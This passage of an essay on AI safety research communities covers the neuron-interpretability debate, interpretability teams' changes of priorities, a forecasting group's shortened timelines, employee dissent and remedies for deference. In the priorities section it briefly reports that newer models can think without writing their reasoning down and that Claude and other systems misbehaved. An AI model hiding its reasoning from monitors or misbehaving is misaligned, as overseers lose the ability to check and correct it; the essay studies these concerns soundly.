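Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Tools and models have improved since then, but some of the difference comes from what counts as a single job, and Cammarata warned readers to treat the 90% as tentative.

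He was not the first to report that neurons were more useful than people thought. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's behaviour could be explained with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. They used this to trace how a model reaches its answers. Cammarata's essay got far more attention. He made a much broader claim and wrote for a wider audience, but it must also have helped that he had co-written the original work. His standing may have sped up the correction, because nobody could dismiss him as a critic who hadn't understood the theory.

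Other researchers questioned the essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Potts doubted the claim about neurons, but Hilton's figure could be right even if every neuron has one clear job, because knowing what each neuron does would not by itself explain how they work together.

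In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). For each word or piece of a word, they switched off all but the most active neurons and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In one model, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons (about 8%) in the parts they tested raised the error by 2.9%.

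A little-known critic, inneratom-ai (2026), then ran the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise, and reported the results on 28 November in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Large models are therefore "cleaner" by proportion but not by number, and the number is what matters to someone trying to read the neurons one at a time. The post had no comments by early December. It is short and very recent, so the lack of comments proves little about how the community treats unknown critics, but a group could easily miss this kind of contribution.

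Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) partly agreed with Cammarata in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, though they tested a narrower claim. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

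The older researchers were right that neurons fire for unrelated reasons. Several later papers had reported this in other models, so the field was not relying only on Cammarata and Olah's example. Shone and Dunlap dispute the inference that such neurons are unreadable. Their 1% cannot confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute one concept today and a different one tomorrow and still pass their test.

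They then used neurons in practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without extra training detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Researchers noticed, reported, partly accepted and began to act on this correction within a year, but Cammarata's retraction came about six years after the original example was published.

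### Changes of plan

Ten days after those posts, Lindsey (2026) announced a contrasting change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to explain a network's mechanisms completely, but over the previous year it had moved toward research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gave several reasons. People have relied on a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something harmful, but newer models can do more thinking without writing it down. Claude and other AI systems had also misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, and such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

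Only this last reason sounds like the correction of a mistake. The others concern new needs, which can justify changing even a sensible plan. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety. The team thanked academics and other safety researchers for helping them reach these conclusions, so they had heard at least some outside criticism.

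Two leading teams changed course within about a year. This may have been a cascade, but they could also have decided separately, because both had met the same difficulties and watched the same models improve. Cammarata argues from his results that the outlook for understanding mechanisms is far better than he had feared. If he is right, the teams may have reduced this work just as it was becoming easier. Anthropic had not made everyone take the same approach, though, since Shone and Dunlap were doing their research in its own fellowship programme.

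Forecasters changed their minds more sharply. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project reported that all the update's authors now expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The main evidence for the new forecast was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

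Because the authors had published their earlier dates, anyone can see how much the dates changed, which is an improvement on most of the SL4 archive. But nobody will know until 2027 or later whether the new date is better than the old one, so the revision can't yet be called a correction. The authors also changed their dates together, based on much the same evidence, so their views should not be counted as independent.

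The update offers an unusual test of deference. Kokotajlo was one of the people in Clarke's survey, and he and his colleagues have now made a large change to their estimate on a known date. A researcher could ask forum users what dates they gave before and after the update, and why. People who had named Kokotajlo were probably following him if they moved their dates by about the same amount and could not describe the new evidence. Those who moved by different amounts and disputed parts of the estimate were probably judging it for themselves.

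### Dissent inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

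The employees believed they had noticed a serious problem, and had reported it at least to one another and to journalists. The companies accepted part of it in their responses. Outsiders cannot tell how many employees "many" refers to or, without seeing the models, whether the employees are right. If a company slows down, outsiders will have trouble telling whether its staff persuaded it unless it says so.

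Employees have more influence than a member of SL4 had, because their employer needs them. They also have more to lose. Loosemore lost access to a mailing list, but a dissenting engineer could lose a salary, shares and the chance to work on the most advanced systems. Leaving does not always help. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough, and some of McLean's interviewees believe the new company intensified the race to build AI.

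### Possible remedies

Clarke proposed that people who report a date also say whose view it depends on. This takes only a sentence and applies Finney's distinction between impressions and beliefs. But the survey showed a weakness in the proposal, because people do not always know how much of their view comes from others. Nobody appears to have tested whether groups that follow this practice make better forecasts.

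Ngo also pointed out that if one person publishes his raw impression and another publishes a figure already adjusted toward the experts, the second will usually look better calibrated. Readers may then defer to the second person, who was already deferring to the experts. So anyone comparing their accuracy needs to know which kind of figure each person gave.

There is better evidence for collecting estimates before discussion begins. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), students answered factual questions several times. When they could see other people's answers, their own grew more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. But Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that exchanging estimates made a group more accurate when everyone in the network had equal influence. When one person was at the centre, the group moved toward that person's answer and was more likely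 to get worse. Both experiments used questions with known answers, and forecasts about AI are much harder to check. The results still suggest that a group can allow discussion but should ask its most prominent member to speak last.

Recording forecasts lets people learn whom to trust. In the tournaments that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran for the US intelligence agencies from 2011, the best forecasters in one year generally remained among the best in the next. The tournament questions usually resolved within about a year, however. Someone could have an excellent record on elections and little idea whether AI will kill everyone, and a correct forecast of extinction could never improve the forecaster's reputation. Keeping records also favours people who make safe predictions, unless someone gives credit for raising a question first, as Ngo wanted.

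Paying critics is more expensive and harder to do well. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI, but the fund collapsed before the deadline. The *First Monday* study treats prize competitions as one of the ways the community sustains itself. When a funder both chooses the question and judges the answers, critics may aim for objections that the judges will find interesting but not too upsetting.

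An easier way to start is to pay people to recheck results that others depend on. Anthropic helped to popularise sparse autoencoders, and in 2023 its researchers gave the median neuron in a small model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. Its fellows later re-examined the case against neurons and published a different conclusion. This is only one example, and the conclusion did not embarrass the company. It would be more impressive if a company funded and published work that gave it a reason to delay a product.

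### Deference as a division of labour

None of these remedies requires everyone to form an independent view, which would waste time. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and a careful forecast takes each of them 200 hours. Forecasting takes about 100 working years in total if everyone does it, but about five if 50 people do it and the rest defer to the average of their forecasts.

The loss in accuracy depends on how independent the forecasters are. With the same correlation ρ as before, the typical error of the average, as a fraction of one person's typical error, is

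√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Forecasters | Correlation between their errors | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 20% |

The extra 950 forecasters would help a good deal if they were independent, but with a correlation of only 0.1, their 95 working years would only reduce the error from 34% to 32%. The community would do much better to keep 50 forecasters and choose people who have read different things, work for different employers and rely on different evidence. If this lowered the correlation to 0.02, the error would fall to 20%.

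The benefit disappears if the more independent people are much worse at forecasting. If their individual errors were twice as large, their average would be off by 40%, and the community would be better off with the original 50. Members of SL4 faced a similar choice when they decided how much to trust Yudkowsky over one another, and they had no record of anyone's forecasts.
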